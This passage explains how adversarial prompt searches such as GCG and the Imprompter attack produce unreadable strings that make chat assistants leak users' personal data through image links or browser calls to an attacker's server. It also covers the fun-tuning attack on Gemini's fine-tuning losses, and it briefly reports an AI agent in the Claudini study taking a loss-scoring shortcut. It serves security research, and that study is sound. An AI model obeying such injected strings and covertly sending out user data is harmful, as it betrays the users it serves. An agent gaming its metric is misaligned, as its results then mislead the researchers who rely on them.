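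One run of the model, plus one calculation back through it from the loss to the input, yields the slopes for every token in every position. The program therefore gets all 640,000 estimates for the price of a few tests. The estimates are rough, because a swap turns one switch fully off and another fully on. It is a bit like predicting the height of the ground a kilometre away from the slope under one's feet. For this reason, GCG uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. In each round, the program

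1. computes the gradient for every position,
2. shortlists the most promising replacement tokens for each position,
3. picks a random sample of the shortlisted swaps and runs the model on each to measure the real loss, and
4. makes the swap with the lowest measured loss.

Suppose the desired output is "Bonjour" and the search starts from the four words "table slow under nine". The loss is 9.0, so the model would reply "Bonjour" about once in 8,100 attempts. The numbers in this example are made up.

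| Swap tested | Estimated loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| "table" → "French" | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| "slow" → "greet" | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| "under" → "}]" | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| "nine" → "matin" | 6.4 | 9.4 |

The program replaces "slow" with "greet", although two other swaps had better estimates. One of those, "matin" (French for "morning"), would have raised the loss. The prompt is now "table greet under nine", with a loss of 6.2, which means the model would produce "Bonjour" about once in 490 attempts. The program must compute a new gradient for the next round because a token's effect depends on its neighbours, and "matin" may well help now that "greet" is there. After more rounds, the search might arrive at "French greet }] matin", with a loss of 0.7 and a probability of about one half for "Bonjour".

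In each round, the published version of the procedure makes the best swap in the sample, even if that swap raises the loss. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, a search for a single 20-token string involved about a quarter of a million tests.

### Why the search doesn't favour readable text

The loss doesn't measure readability, so the program would choose "French greet }] matin" over "Say hello in French" if the readable prompt had even a slightly higher loss. If the readable prompt had the lower loss, the search might still never reach it. Grammar depends on several words fitting together, but GCG changes one word at a time and evaluates each swap only by its effect on the loss. To get from "French greet }] matin" to "Say hello in French", it would have to replace all four words, passing through prompts such as "Say greet }] matin", and it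 would be likely to do so only if those prompts happened to have low losses too. The shortlists also draw on the whole vocabulary, so a bracket or a fragment of Hungarian can be chosen as readily as an English word.

### Making one string work in many conversations

A string tuned to a single conversation may fail in another. This matters for data theft because the attacker has to finish the string before seeing what the victim writes.

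Zou and colleagues dealt with the equivalent problem for jailbreaks by adding up the losses for 25 requests and searching for one string that lowered the total. The search started with one request and added another each time the string worked on all the current ones. On Llama 2 7B, a single string found this way worked on 84 per cent of 100 requests that the search had not used. They could also add up losses from several models, hoping the string would work on models they had no access to.

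Google DeepMind applies the same idea to private data when it tests its Gemini models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 prompts for each type of attack, and every prompt contained a different invented secret, such as a passport number. The researchers searched for strings using random batches from one part of this collection and measured success on another part. A string that worked for only one passport number would score close to zero. Imprompter also used a modified form of GCG.

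### The forerunners of GCG

The gradient shortcut is older than chat assistants. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to choose which single character to change in a news article so that a program that sorted articles by topic would misclassify it. In one example, a report on the centenary of the South African township of Soweto ended with "a mood of optimism". Changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the program's classification from world news, with 57 per cent confidence, to science and technology, with 95 per cent.

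HotFlip's texts were meant to stay readable, and they did. When people sorted the altered articles, their median accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Fooling a classifier by swapping whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech, and they fooled a classifier of film reviews in only 41 cases, 2 per cent of those they tried. Later researchers dropped such requirements, so their searches had far more possible texts to choose from.

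In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wanted to find out what language models had learned, and suspected that handwritten prompts were a poor way to test this. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive. Their handwritten prompt put "this movie was" after the review and had the model RoBERTa fill in the next word, which gave the right answer 85 per cent of the time. AutoPrompt's search replaced those three words with "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and reached 91 per cent. Unreadable prompts were a by-product of trying to get better answers before anyone used them to steal data.

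AutoPrompt picks one position in each round and tests replacements only there. GCG pools the shortlisted replacements for all positions and tests a sample of them. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, this change had a large effect on the hardest task, making a model output a given harmful sentence word for word. With the same number of tests per round, GCG succeeded with 88 per cent of the sentences on Vicuna 7B, compared with 25 per cent for AutoPrompt. On Llama 2 7B, the figures were 57 and 3 per cent. When any compliant answer counted as a success, AutoPrompt was nearly as good as GCG on Vicuna, at 95 per cent against 99.

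### What the searcher needs to see

GCG needs gradients, so the attacker must have access to the model's parameters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: an attacker may see everything inside the model, only the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or only its replies.

An attacker who sees only probabilities can still calculate the loss, but has to guess which swaps are worth testing. Random guesses can still work well. One of Shi and colleagues' methods starts with a plain request to email the user's secret to the attacker. If the model doesn't comply, the program adds random tokens to the end and keeps them only if they raise the probability of success. In early tests, this was more efficient than GCG at finding strings that worked across different conversations, so the team stopped evaluating GCG.

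The search is harder still when the attacker cannot see the probabilities either. In the "Bonjour" example, the first swap made the desired reply over 16 times as likely, but it would still appear only once in about 490 attempts. Someone who saw only the replies would need hundreds of them to notice any progress. Attackers in this position usually have another language model write and revise whole prompts, since a rewording can visibly change the reply when swapping a single token would not. Shi and colleagues found that such a method had a success rate close to 100 per cent in nearly all their settings against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. But a language model that writes prompts tends to write sentences, so this method is less suited to producing unreadable text.

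The remaining option is to run GCG on an open model and hope that the string transfers. Zou and colleagues made three short strings on open models and tried them on commercial ones with 388 harmful requests. The best string for each model succeeded 47 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5, about 35 per cent on GPT-4 and 2 per cent on Claude 2. When an attack counted as successful if any string worked, including one made by joining the three, the rate rose to 87 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 47 per cent on GPT-4 but stayed at 2 per cent on Claude 2. The researchers suggest that the GPT models may have been easier targets because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. They also found that a longer search could produce a string that transferred less well, because it fitted the open models too closely.

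### Losses from Google's fine-tuning service

By 2024, several companies had stopped giving customers the probabilities that a search needs, or gave them only for the few most likely tokens. Those probabilities don't help an attacker whose desired output starts out very unlikely. Labunets and colleagues, including some of the Imprompter researchers, found that the same information was available elsewhere.

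Google, like other vendors, let customers fine-tune its models by training them further on pairs of inputs and desired outputs that the customers uploaded. The service reported the loss during training so that customers could see whether it was working. In an attack they call fun-tuning, Labunets and colleagues uploaded candidate prompts as the inputs and the attacker's desired reply as the output, and chose training settings that barely changed the model. They could then use the reported losses to estimate how likely the unmodified model was to give the desired reply to each candidate.

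The signal was noisy, partly because the service returned the losses in a shuffled order, and the team's reconstruction of that order misplaced 7 to 8 per cent of them. Each reported loss also included an unknown component that depended on the input. This hardly mattered for long outputs, but for short ones it could change which candidate looked best. When the researchers compared ten candidates at a time, the one with the lowest reported loss was usually among the best few, though not always the best. That is accurate enough for a search, which only has to choose better than chance in most rounds.

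The researchers tested the attack on 40 examples from PurpleLlama, a public benchmark from Meta. In each example, a document or code contains an instruction meant to divert the model from the user's question, for instance by making it misstate what the code does. The search left this instruction in plain English and placed optimised tokens before and after it. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the reported losses.

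| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction alone | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search fed random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search fed reported losses | 65.3% | 82.0% |

The control shows that the leaked losses account for only a little over half of the improvement. The rest came from surrounding the instruction with random tokens and trying many versions. For each example, Labunets and colleagues counted the version that worked best. This favours both searches over the plain instruction, which had only one version. The difference between the last two rows, about 21 percentage points on each model, is therefore the fair measure of the leak's effect.

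All the attacks together cost less than $10 because fine-tuning was free at the time, but a single example took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The attack succeeded only around 10 to 20 per cent of the time when the instruction tried to send the user to a fake password page. The strings also worked over 80 per cent of the time on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, but so did those from the control, so the leaked losses made little difference there.

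The experiment is limited evidence about attacks like the one on Alice, for two reasons. Each string was made for one known document and one known question, whereas Alice's attacker had to prepare for a conversation that hadn't happened yet. Labunets and colleagues mention that Google's own team, with internal access and 15 million queries, made general-use strings that leaked data from Gemini 1.5 Flash in at most 9 per cent of cases. The experiment's strings were also only partly obfuscated, because a person who opened the document would see a legible instruction in the middle of the jumble. Fun-tuning showed that a token-by-token search could work against a closed model, but not that it could find a fully unreadable instruction.

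### Google's response

The team told Google about the problem in November 2024, and Google changed the service in early April 2025. Customers could no longer make the training steps extremely small, and the service processed at least four examples together so that they could not match a reported loss to a single input.

Labunets and colleagues had argued that this kind of fix would be hard for a vendor to accept. Developers want fine control over step size because small steps can make training more stable and the right size depends on the amount of data. They also need the losses to tell whether training is working. Inspecting the uploaded examples would not catch every attack, because an attacker can encode them. Google evidently decided that its customers could manage without the most extreme settings. That seems reasonable, since the attack relied on steps so small that the model learned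 almost nothing.

There was little time to see how developers would respond to the attack. Google retired the Gemini API's last tunable model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, in May 2025, according to its help page *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, last updated in November 2025. On the page, Google doesn't mention the attack and says it plans to bring fine-tuning back. Customers could still fine-tune models through Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses. Labunets and colleagues had tried to check the limits there in April 2025, but access errors stopped them. They also noticed that OpenAI had begun to refuse very small training steps around January 2025, before they had sent it any report, and they don't know why.

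### Searches on newer models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still described gradient-based attacks as unreliable, partly because changing a single word can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, and partly because the existing methods are slow and need a lot of tuning. They generally recommended methods that work with whole pieces of text. Their own gradient-based attack nevertheless succeeded 96 per cent of the time against one defence, a protective prompt meant to stop jailbreaks, and a method without gradients reached 98 per cent.

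*Claudini* (2026) suggests that much of the unreliability came from poor tuning. The researchers gave AI agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published search methods and had them write better ones. The agents repeatedly proposed a method, ran it and checked the resulting loss. Most of the progress came from combining parts of existing methods and adjusting their settings, and the agents had few new ideas.

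The most relevant test used Meta-SecAlign 70B, an open-weight model trained to resist prompt injection. The attacker's string sat in the part of the input that the model should treat as data, and was meant to make it reply "Hacked" instead of answering the user. The agents' best methods succeeded with all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier method succeeded with 82 per cent, even after automatic tuning. The agents had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. They had developed their methods by trying to make three smaller, unrelated models output random tokens.

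Cherepanova and Zou almost always failed when they used GCG to find prompts that make a model output random tokens. In *Claudini*, the best method from Claude reached a loss of 0.26 on unseen random targets, compared with 2.45 for the best tuned earlier method. The two studies used different models and string lengths, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the difficulty seems to have come partly from the search method rather than the models.

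Another agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found a shortcut within eight attempts. The prompt was longer than the target, so the agent could start the search from a prompt that already contained the target. This solution scored very well on the loss, the measure the researchers had set, but they excluded it because they wanted better search methods.

All of these methods need gradients, so *Claudini* is evidence only about open-weight models. An attacker targeting a closed model such as Claude or Gemini would still depend on transfer from another model or on some leak of the losses. "Hacked" is also the same word in every conversation, unlike the address that a data-stealing string must produce, which varies.

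## How did the Imprompter attack work?

In *Imprompter*, Xiaohan Fu and six colleagues at the University of California San Diego and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore looked for unreadable strings that a language model would follow as an instruction to pick out certain details from the conversation and put them into a web address. They ran the search on open-weight models with a modified version of GCG, then tried the best strings on commercial chat assistants.

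### The attacker, the victim and the models

The attacker needs a web server that records incoming requests and an open-weight model closely related to the one inside the product. They cannot see the conversation and have no access to the vendor's systems. The user is honest, and nobody has tampered with the product's model.

Attackers also need a way to get the string to the model. They could post it on social media or a site for sharing prompts, claiming that it does something useful, or put it in a web page or email that the user will ask the agent to read. Fu and colleagues compare shared prompts to malware. People already share machine-optimised prompts for harmless purposes, so a strange-looking one may not arouse suspicion. In the text experiments, the string was always the user's own next message, so the results mainly concern strings that victims paste in themselves. A string in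 a web page would also have to overcome any training the model has had against obeying retrieved text.

The researchers looked for products that could contact any web address and had a related open-weight model small enough to fit on the graphics cards available to them. Two commercial assistants qualified, and the researchers built a third agent themselves.

| Open model used for the search | Where the string was meant to work | Tool misused |
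|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion parameters | LeChat, the assistant of the French company Mistral | Image display |
| GLM-4, 9 billion parameters | ChatGLM, a Chinese assistant | Image display, web browser |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | The researchers' own agent | Web browser |

They had to build the Llama agent because Meta's own assistant removed any web address that the model wrote.

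Fu and colleagues didn't know which models ran inside LeChat and ChatGLM. They assumed that these resembled the open releases, and they acknowledge that the attack may not transfer to a product without a similar open model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* later reported that strings optimised on open models did not transfer to frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, though this could change as open models catch up.

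### Why stealing data is harder than a jailbreak

Fu and colleagues chose to send the data out through web addresses because most of the agents they surveyed could open them in some way. They set two goals. One was to leak the key words that reveal what a conversation is about. The other was to leak personal data such as names, phone numbers, email addresses and passport numbers, along with a few words about the user's purpose, such as applying for a visa. They did not expect a string to extract all of this data, since an attacker can do harm with part of it.

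To jailbreak a model, Zou and colleagues specified only the first words of a compliant answer and left the rest to the model, because a jailbreaker doesn't care how the answer is phrased. An attacker who wants to steal data needs the model to write an exact tool call, with every bracket and slash in place, that contains facts from a conversation the attacker has never seen.

The attack works only if the model writes the tool call with exactly the right syntax. If a bracket is missing, the surrounding software treats the call as part of the answer. It sends no request and shows the failed call on the screen, where the text may include the victim's phone number. The attack also fails if the model writes a correct image link inside a code block, the box in which chat windows display program code, because the window shows the link as text instead of loading the image.

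An earlier experiment by many of the same researchers illustrates the difference in difficulty. In *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples* (2023), Fu, Wang and colleagues altered pictures so that a small open model would produce a tool call when a user asked about the picture. They tried each type of call with three pictures and kept the best of three attempts for each.

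| Tool call | Contents | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all emails | Always the same | 90–98% |
| Book a plane ticket | Always the same, but long and full of symbols | 0–44% |
| Open a web address containing the user's own words | Different each time | 0–10% |

The 2023 attack was unreliable when the required format was complicated, and it rarely worked when the contents depended on the conversation. Imprompter's task was easier in one respect, because its web address needed only a few terms separated by slashes or plus signs, whereas the 2023 address had to contain a full copy of what the user had written, with spaces and punctuation converted into the codes that web addresses require.

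### Example conversations

To find strings that would work on unknown conversations, the researchers collected real ones and wrote the ideal tool call for each.

For the key words, the researchers took 100 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of about 53,000 chats that people had with ChatGPT in late 2022 and early 2023. They asked the model under attack to list a couple of key words for each conversation and put its answer into the web address. Willison describes one example from the published training data, a conversation about dividing customers into groups. The matching tool call was an image link whose address ended in "Homogeneity", "Distinctiveness" and "Stability". Using the model's own key words made the search for the string easier, because the string only had to make the model put those words in the address, without changing which words it picked.

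The personal data came from *WildChat*, a collection of a million conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. For *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 sort 5,000 of these conversations by sensitive topic, including applications for jobs, visas and the like. Fu and colleagues searched that category by hand and found 49 conversations with genuine personal data. They filled in invented details where WildChat's publishers had blacked out the real ones. They then marked what a string should extract from each conversation, starting from a draft by GPT-4o. They used 24 of the conversations for the search and 25 for testing.

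This sample is small and favours the attacker. The test conversations contained 7.4 personal details on average, so the sample represents someone like Alice, who is applying for a job, better than someone asking for a recipe. Mireshghallah and colleagues found some identifying information in over 70 per cent of the WildChat queries they examined, but most of it was names of people and organisations, some possibly fictional. Email and street addresses were among the rarest types.

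### The loss, term by term

For a candidate string x, the main part of the loss is

L(x) = the average of −log P(y | c; x),

where c is a training conversation, y is the ideal tool call for it, and the average runs over the conversations. Since y is different for each one, a string can't achieve a low loss by forcing one fixed output. It has to make the model use what is in c.

This loss treats all the tokens of y alike, which doesn't match what the attacker wants. Suppose the ideal call contains the key words "merger" and "budget", and the model writes "merger" and "finance" instead. The attacker has lost very little, but L may rise sharply. If the model gets the words right and is slightly more likely to leave out a bracket, L barely changes, although each missing bracket ruins a call. Fu and colleagues therefore added a second term:

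L_joint(x) = L(x) + λ · L_syn(x).

L_syn ("syn" is short for syntax) is the average of −log P(s | c; x), where s is the opening that all the ideal tool calls share, from the first character to the point where the victim's data starts. The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of L_syn. Every y starts with s, so L already includes the loss for s once, and setting λ to 1 counts it twice.

For a harmless example of the effect, suppose a conversation about a trip to Norway mentions Oslo and Bergen. The ideal tool call is `get_weather(city="Oslo")`, and the shared opening is everything before "Oslo". The figures for the two candidate strings are made up.

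| | String A | String B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct opening | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the correct rest, given the opening | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the whole call | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| L | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| L_syn | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| L_joint with λ = 1 | 1.82 | 2.92 |

L alone doesn't distinguish the two strings, but the joint loss is lower for string A. With string A, the model starts a proper tool call nine times out of ten. When it doesn't name Oslo, it may well name Bergen, which would be just as useful to someone who wanted any city from the conversation. With string B, the model usually makes no call.

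The extra term doesn't cover the end of the call, because the closing bracket comes after the victim's data and so isn't part of the shared opening. The term also isn't always necessary. The researchers set λ to zero for two of the twelve text strings they published, both aimed at GLM-4's web browser, and those two still produced well-formed calls in most tests.

The search swapped tokens, as GCG does. Each round tested candidates on a random sample of the conversations, because measuring every candidate on every conversation would have been slow. A mediocre string can look good on an easy sample, so the program kept a short list of the best strings so far and measured them again on each new sample, alongside the new candidates. Most searches took less than a day.

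### How the instruction becomes unreadable

The text is unreadable because of the chosen starting point and the rules about which tokens the program may use. L_joint itself contains no term for obfuscation.

GCG searches often start from a row of exclamation marks. Fu and colleagues write that such a search would hardly ever have succeeded for a goal this difficult. They started from a rough version of the instruction in plain English, with punctuation marks scattered among the words. The marks break up the sentence and give the search extra positions to fill. Starting from meaningful text had also helped in the evil-twin experiments.

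The result may still be readable, however, because a word stays in the string until the program finds a better token to replace it. The first of the researchers' two remedies was to bar English words as replacements, so that any new token had to be a symbol or come from another language, such as Russian, Chinese or Hindi. For example, a search with English barred might turn the harmless instruction "Name! two cities, from ! the text above" into something like "Name} zwei città, из ;; the text oben". "Name" and "the text" remain because the rule applies only to new tokens.

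The second remedy was to run the search again. When a result was still too readable, the researchers replaced the revealing words with punctuation marks and used the altered text as the new starting point. They produced the string for stealing personal data from LeChat this way. The plain instruction had a perplexity of 110, which the first search raised to about 1,900 and the second to about 7,500.

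Only five of the twelve strings came from a search that banned English, and the LeChat string was not one of them. For the other seven, the program could choose any ordinary token, including English words, and it still produced a jumble.

According to Willison, the strings exploit the models' knowledge of many languages by mixing in foreign tokens that have the same effect as the original words. Some replacements are indeed translations. In one string, the search replaced "above" with the Chinese word for it. Others are code fragments or people's names with no obvious connection to the task, and may be fillers of the kind that Rakotonirina and colleagues later described.

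The translations also make the strings easier to understand for people who read the other language. One string made for GLM-4 contains a Chinese phrase that refers to the important part of the questions and answers above, followed by the English "word". An English speaker would see noise, but many users of ChatGLM, a Chinese product, could easily read the phrase. Fu and colleagues point out that an attacker can restrict the vocabulary in other ways, so an attacker could presumably exclude Chinese too.

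Each of the twelve strings also contains the attacker's domain name in ordinary letters. This is more or less unavoidable, since the model can't send data to an address it hasn't been given. The researchers picked a domain that doesn't look much like a web address, so it stands out less among the other fragments.

### From the pasted text to the attacker's server

In Alice's case, the attack takes four steps.

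| What happens | What Alice sees |
|---|---|
| She pastes the string into the chat along with her cover letter. | Her own letter and a jumble of scripts and symbols |
| The model reads both as one sequence of tokens. It writes an image link whose address contains her name, phone number, email address and home town, separated by slashes. | Nothing, because the chat window doesn't display image links as text |
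| The chat window treats the link as a picture, and her browser requests it from the attacker's server. | Nothing |
| The server records the requested address and sends back a single transparent pixel. | An empty reply |

The chat window displays a picture and the browser fetches a file, as they do in ordinary chats, and no software malfunctions at any point.

Imprompter's empty reply is a weakness compared with the earlier image attack. In 2023, Fu and colleagues wanted the model to answer the user's question normally and add the tool call, so they included the normal answer in the loss. Their human judges found 77 per cent of the answers to general questions natural and reasonable, compared with 86 per cent without the attack. In Imprompter, the desired output is only the tool call. This makes the search simpler, but gives a user who gets no answer some reason to be suspicious.

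In the versions that use a browsing tool, the model writes a call to the tool, and the agent's software opens the address. The attacker's server receives the same stolen words, but the request would normally come from the computer that runs the agent, so it doesn't necessarily reveal the user's IP address.

### The image version

Fu and colleagues also hid the instruction in pictures. The victim uploads an altered image and types a question, which may be unrelated to the picture. The researchers used six base images, including a llama, several stock photographs and a plain white square. They found no commercial assistant that met all their conditions, so they tested these images only on their own computers, with PaliGemma, a Google model of 3 billion parameters. PaliGemma was too weak to choose good key words for the training examples, so the researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to choose them.

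Images are easier to optimise than text because a pixel's brightness can change very slightly, so the program can follow the gradient in small steps instead of testing swaps of whole tokens. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, show how large this advantage was shortly before GCG appeared. They tested two existing text-search methods on the older model GPT-2, using problems they had already solved by brute force. The better method solved 11 per cent. With images, they made all four models they tested produce toxic text every time. They suspected that the text attacks failed because the methods were weak, not because the models were safe, and GCG's results soon afterwards suggest that they were right.

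An image also doesn't need to be obfuscated the way a text does, because people can't tell what a model will do with a picture by looking at it, though they may notice that something is wrong with it. On a standard similarity scale, where 1 means identical, the altered pictures of 2023 scored around 0.9, and people usually see no difference at that level. The Imprompter pictures scored between 0.58 and 0.79. The researchers had not tried to keep the changes small, and they note that the noise was especially hard to spot in only one picture, a photograph of doughnuts with a blurred background and dotted frosting.

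## How well did Imprompter work?

In the most successful test on a commercial product, an Imprompter string made Mistral's LeChat write a correct image link in all 25 conversations, and the links contained about two-fifths of the users' personal details. A plain-language prompt asking for the same thing produced a correct link in 11 of the 25. Results on the Chinese assistant ChatGLM were more mixed, and one string leaked nothing.

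### What the researchers measured

Fu and colleagues scored the replies in four ways. The measure they considered most important was the share of replies with a correct tool call, meaning one in exactly the required format. Precision was the share of terms in the web address that were personal details from the conversation, and recall was the share of the conversation's personal details that appeared in the address. They also used GPT-4o to judge whether the address revealed anything about the subject of the conversation or the user's purpose.

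Suppose a letter contains a name, a phone number, an email address, a street address and a passport number, and the web address contains the first three and the words "visa application". Recall is 3/5, or 60 per cent. Precision is 3/4, or 75 per cent, because "visa application" counts as a mistake even though the attacker wanted it. The test conversations contained 7.4 personal details on average, and a web address with that many correct details and one such term would have a precision of about 88 per cent. The precision figures therefore understate how well the attack did what it was designed to do.

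GPT-4o's judgement is a lenient measure, since any hint of the user's purpose is enough for GPT-4o to answer yes. The researchers treat it as secondary.

Precision and recall are calculated only from conversations in which the model made a correct call. A prompt that worked once in 25 attempts but extracted everything that time would score 100 per cent on both. A fair comparison of two prompts requires multiplying each one's recall by its share of correct calls.

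### Personal data

The researchers ran each prompt once on each of the 25 test conversations. The last column of the table is 7.4 multiplied by the share of correct calls and by recall. It is a rough estimate, because conversations with correct calls may have contained more or fewer details than the others.

| Assistant and prompt | Correct calls | Precision | Recall | Purpose revealed | Details leaked per conversation |
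|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, optimised string | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% | 88% | 3.0 |
| LeChat, plain language | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% | 36% | 1.6 |
| ChatGLM, first string | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| ChatGLM, second string | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% | 88% | 4.3 |
| ChatGLM, plain language | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% | 100% | 1.4 |

On LeChat, the string leaked about twice as much as the plain prompt, entirely because it triggered the tool more often. When the plain prompt worked, it extracted about 3.6 details, compared with 3.0 for the string. This small difference may be misleading, because the plain prompt's figure comes from only 11 conversations, which may have been the easy ones.

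The difference in correct calls is too large to be luck. With 25 successes out of 25, the true rate is probably above 86 per cent, while 11 out of 25 is compatible with anything from about 24 to 65 per cent. But the search tested thousands of candidates before it arrived at the string, while the plain prompt was a single, untuned version. Rewording it a few times might have raised its score considerably. The result is therefore good evidence that an attacker can hide the instruction without losing reliability, but weaker evidence that a model follows a jumble more readily than the best plain sentence.

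The share of correct calls isn't enough on its own to judge the attack. With the first ChatGLM string, the model made the call in 24 of 25 conversations, but the only term it put in the address was a piece of the prompt itself. The attacker's server would have received 24 requests containing nothing about the users' conversations.

The second string had the opposite fault. Its precision and recall together imply that a typical address contained about 13 terms, fewer than five of them personal details. That would hardly hinder an attacker, who can easily pick out a phone number from 13 terms.

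The plain prompt's score of 100 per cent on ChatGLM is inconsistent with the researchers' own scoring rule. The rule counts a conversation without a correct call as a no, so the score could not exceed 40 per cent. The reported figure probably covers only the ten conversations with a correct call.

### Local tests as a guide to the products

The researchers had first tested the same prompts on the open-weight models. For Mistral, these tests predicted the product's behaviour well. On Mistral Nemo, the obfuscated prompt produced a correct call every time, with a precision of 79.8 per cent and a recall of 47.0 per cent. The plain prompt produced one 40 per cent of the time.

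Results on the open GLM-4 model were a poor guide to results on ChatGLM. By the same calculation as in the table, the two strings leaked about 1.5 and 1.1 details per conversation on GLM-4, fewer than the plain prompt's 2.3. On ChatGLM, the first string leaked nothing and the second leaked the most of any string. Fu and colleagues suspect that the model behind ChatGLM is much larger than the one they optimised against, and substantially different. An attacker could still find out which string works by opening an account and trying both.

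### The "nearly 80%" in the abstract

The string's precision was 70.4 per cent on LeChat and 79.8 per cent on Mistral Nemo, which Fu and colleagues ran on their own computers. The paper's abstract reports "a nearly 80% success rate in an end-to-end evaluation" on LeChat, and the introduction describes this figure as precision, but it comes from the Mistral Nemo test. An earlier draft had the same phrase and the same results, and the revised version of 22 October 2024 still contains both.

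Calling the figure a success rate is also misleading, because precision doesn't measure how often the attack works. If success means that the assistant sends a request containing some of the user's data, the rate on LeChat may have been close to 100 per cent. If it means obtaining all the personal details, the closest figure available is the average recall of 41 per cent. Fu and colleagues don't report how many users lost enough data to be identified, which would probably matter most to a victim.

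The press repeated the number without the distinction. Cluley (2024) wrote in *AI chatbots can be tricked by hackers into stealing your data*, an article for the security company Bitdefender, that the technique had a nearly 80 per cent success rate at extracting personal data.

### Key words

The researchers tested the strings designed to leak key words on 100 ShareGPT conversations that the search had not used, with three runs for each. The table gives the share of correct calls on the open models. Where it gives two figures for the strings, they come from separate searches.

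| Model and tool | Plain prompt | Optimised strings |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, image display | 86% | 90%, 90% |
| GLM-4, image display | 0% | 90%, 84% |
| GLM-4, browser, words joined by plus signs | 32% | 92% |
| GLM-4, browser, words joined by slashes | 64% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1, browser | 72% | 79%, 82% |

The obfuscated strings outperformed the plain prompt in every comparison, by 4 to 90 percentage points. GLM-4 never produced an image link in response to the plain prompt, so almost any working string would have looked impressive by comparison.

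On Mistral Nemo, the plain prompt triggered the tool nearly as often as the two strings did, but what the model sent differed. GPT-4o, used as a judge, found something important about the conversation in 38 per cent of cases with the plain prompt, and in 84 and 77 per cent with the two strings. In this test, unlike the one with personal data, the strings seem to have improved the model's choice of words to send. The evidence is weak, because the researchers themselves found GPT-4o unreliable in this role.

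Precision, the researchers' main measure of the key words' quality, is inconclusive. It is the share of the extracted words that also occur in the conversation, after a program has removed filler words and reduced the rest to their stems. It was about 86 per cent for the plain prompt and both strings. An unimportant word counts as correct if the user wrote it, but a word that summarises the conversation well counts as wrong if the conversation doesn't contain it, such as "banking" for a conversation about financing. The researchers did not measure recall for key words.

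Fu and colleagues ran the best string for each assistant on the product itself, once for each of 98 of these conversations, after removing two that the products flagged as harmful. The LeChat string made a correct call in 84.7 per cent of them, with a precision of 70.1 per cent, and GPT-4o found something important in 66.3 per cent. For ChatGLM, the figures were 99.0, 62.5 and 59.2 per cent. Both strings had extracted words more accurately on the open models. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to the products' answers, which often contain code blocks, search results or charts, whereas the conversations used to find the strings contained only plain text.

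The products allowed only about 35 of these conversations a day, so the researchers did not test the plain-language prompts for key words there. The evidence that the strings work better than plain language on real products therefore comes from the 25 conversations with personal data.

The researchers also tried LeChat's personal-data string on the 98 ordinary conversations, most of which contained little personal data. LeChat still wrote a correct image link in 90.8 per cent of them. GPT-4o judged that the link's URL revealed something about the conversation in about a third of cases. Someone who pasted the string after asking for a recipe would probably still have sent the attacker their IP address, and possibly what they planned to cook.

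The altered pictures did about as well as text in the local tests. Given the six pictures, PaliGemma made correct calls 82 to 88 per cent of the time, with a precision of 73 to 86 per cent. These results are for key words only.

### When the attack failed

In the product tests, the optimised strings failed to produce a correct call 28 times, mostly on LeChat with ordinary conversations. Fu and colleagues report that when this happened, the assistant usually replied with a list of key words in plain text. Occasionally it wrote the right image link inside a code block, and in rare cases it gave an irrelevant answer.

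A failed attack may therefore be easier to notice than a successful one. If a user pastes in a prompt advertised as a way to polish a cover letter and gets back only a list of words from the letter, the user has reason to suspect that the prompt was written to extract information.

Even when the attack succeeds, the user can see that the reply is empty. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!* (2026), a study of prompt injection in tool-using agents, separates attacks that the agent reports in its final answer from those it carries out without mentioning them while answering normally. Imprompter falls between the two, because the assistant hides what it did but doesn't answer the user's question. None of the four measures in the Imprompter paper reflects whether a user would become suspicious.

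### How far the results apply

Each personal-data result on the products comes from a single run over 25 conversations. Because assistants' wording is partly random, a second run would have given somewhat different numbers. The researchers also picked the strings that had done best in their local tests, which used the same conversations as the product tests. This probably inflated the results a little, but it can't explain a difference as large as the one between 25 and 11 correct calls.

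The LeChat results may also apply to only some of its users. According to Mistral AI's *Changelog*, the assistant offered a choice of models when it launched in February 2024. Fu and colleagues label the product "LeChat Nemo", so they seem to have tested the option closest to the open model on which they had made the strings. They report no results for Mistral's larger models. The mismatch on ChatGLM suggests that a string's effect can change a great deal when the product's model is less closely related to the one used to make the string.

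### Can people really not read the strings?

Fu and colleagues judged whether the strings were unreadable by looking at them and measuring their perplexity. They report no test with human readers. All twelve strings easily meet their criterion, which is a perplexity far above the plain version's. The plain prompts scored between 117 and 616 for key words and 110 for personal data, while the strings scored between about 1,900 and 57,000.

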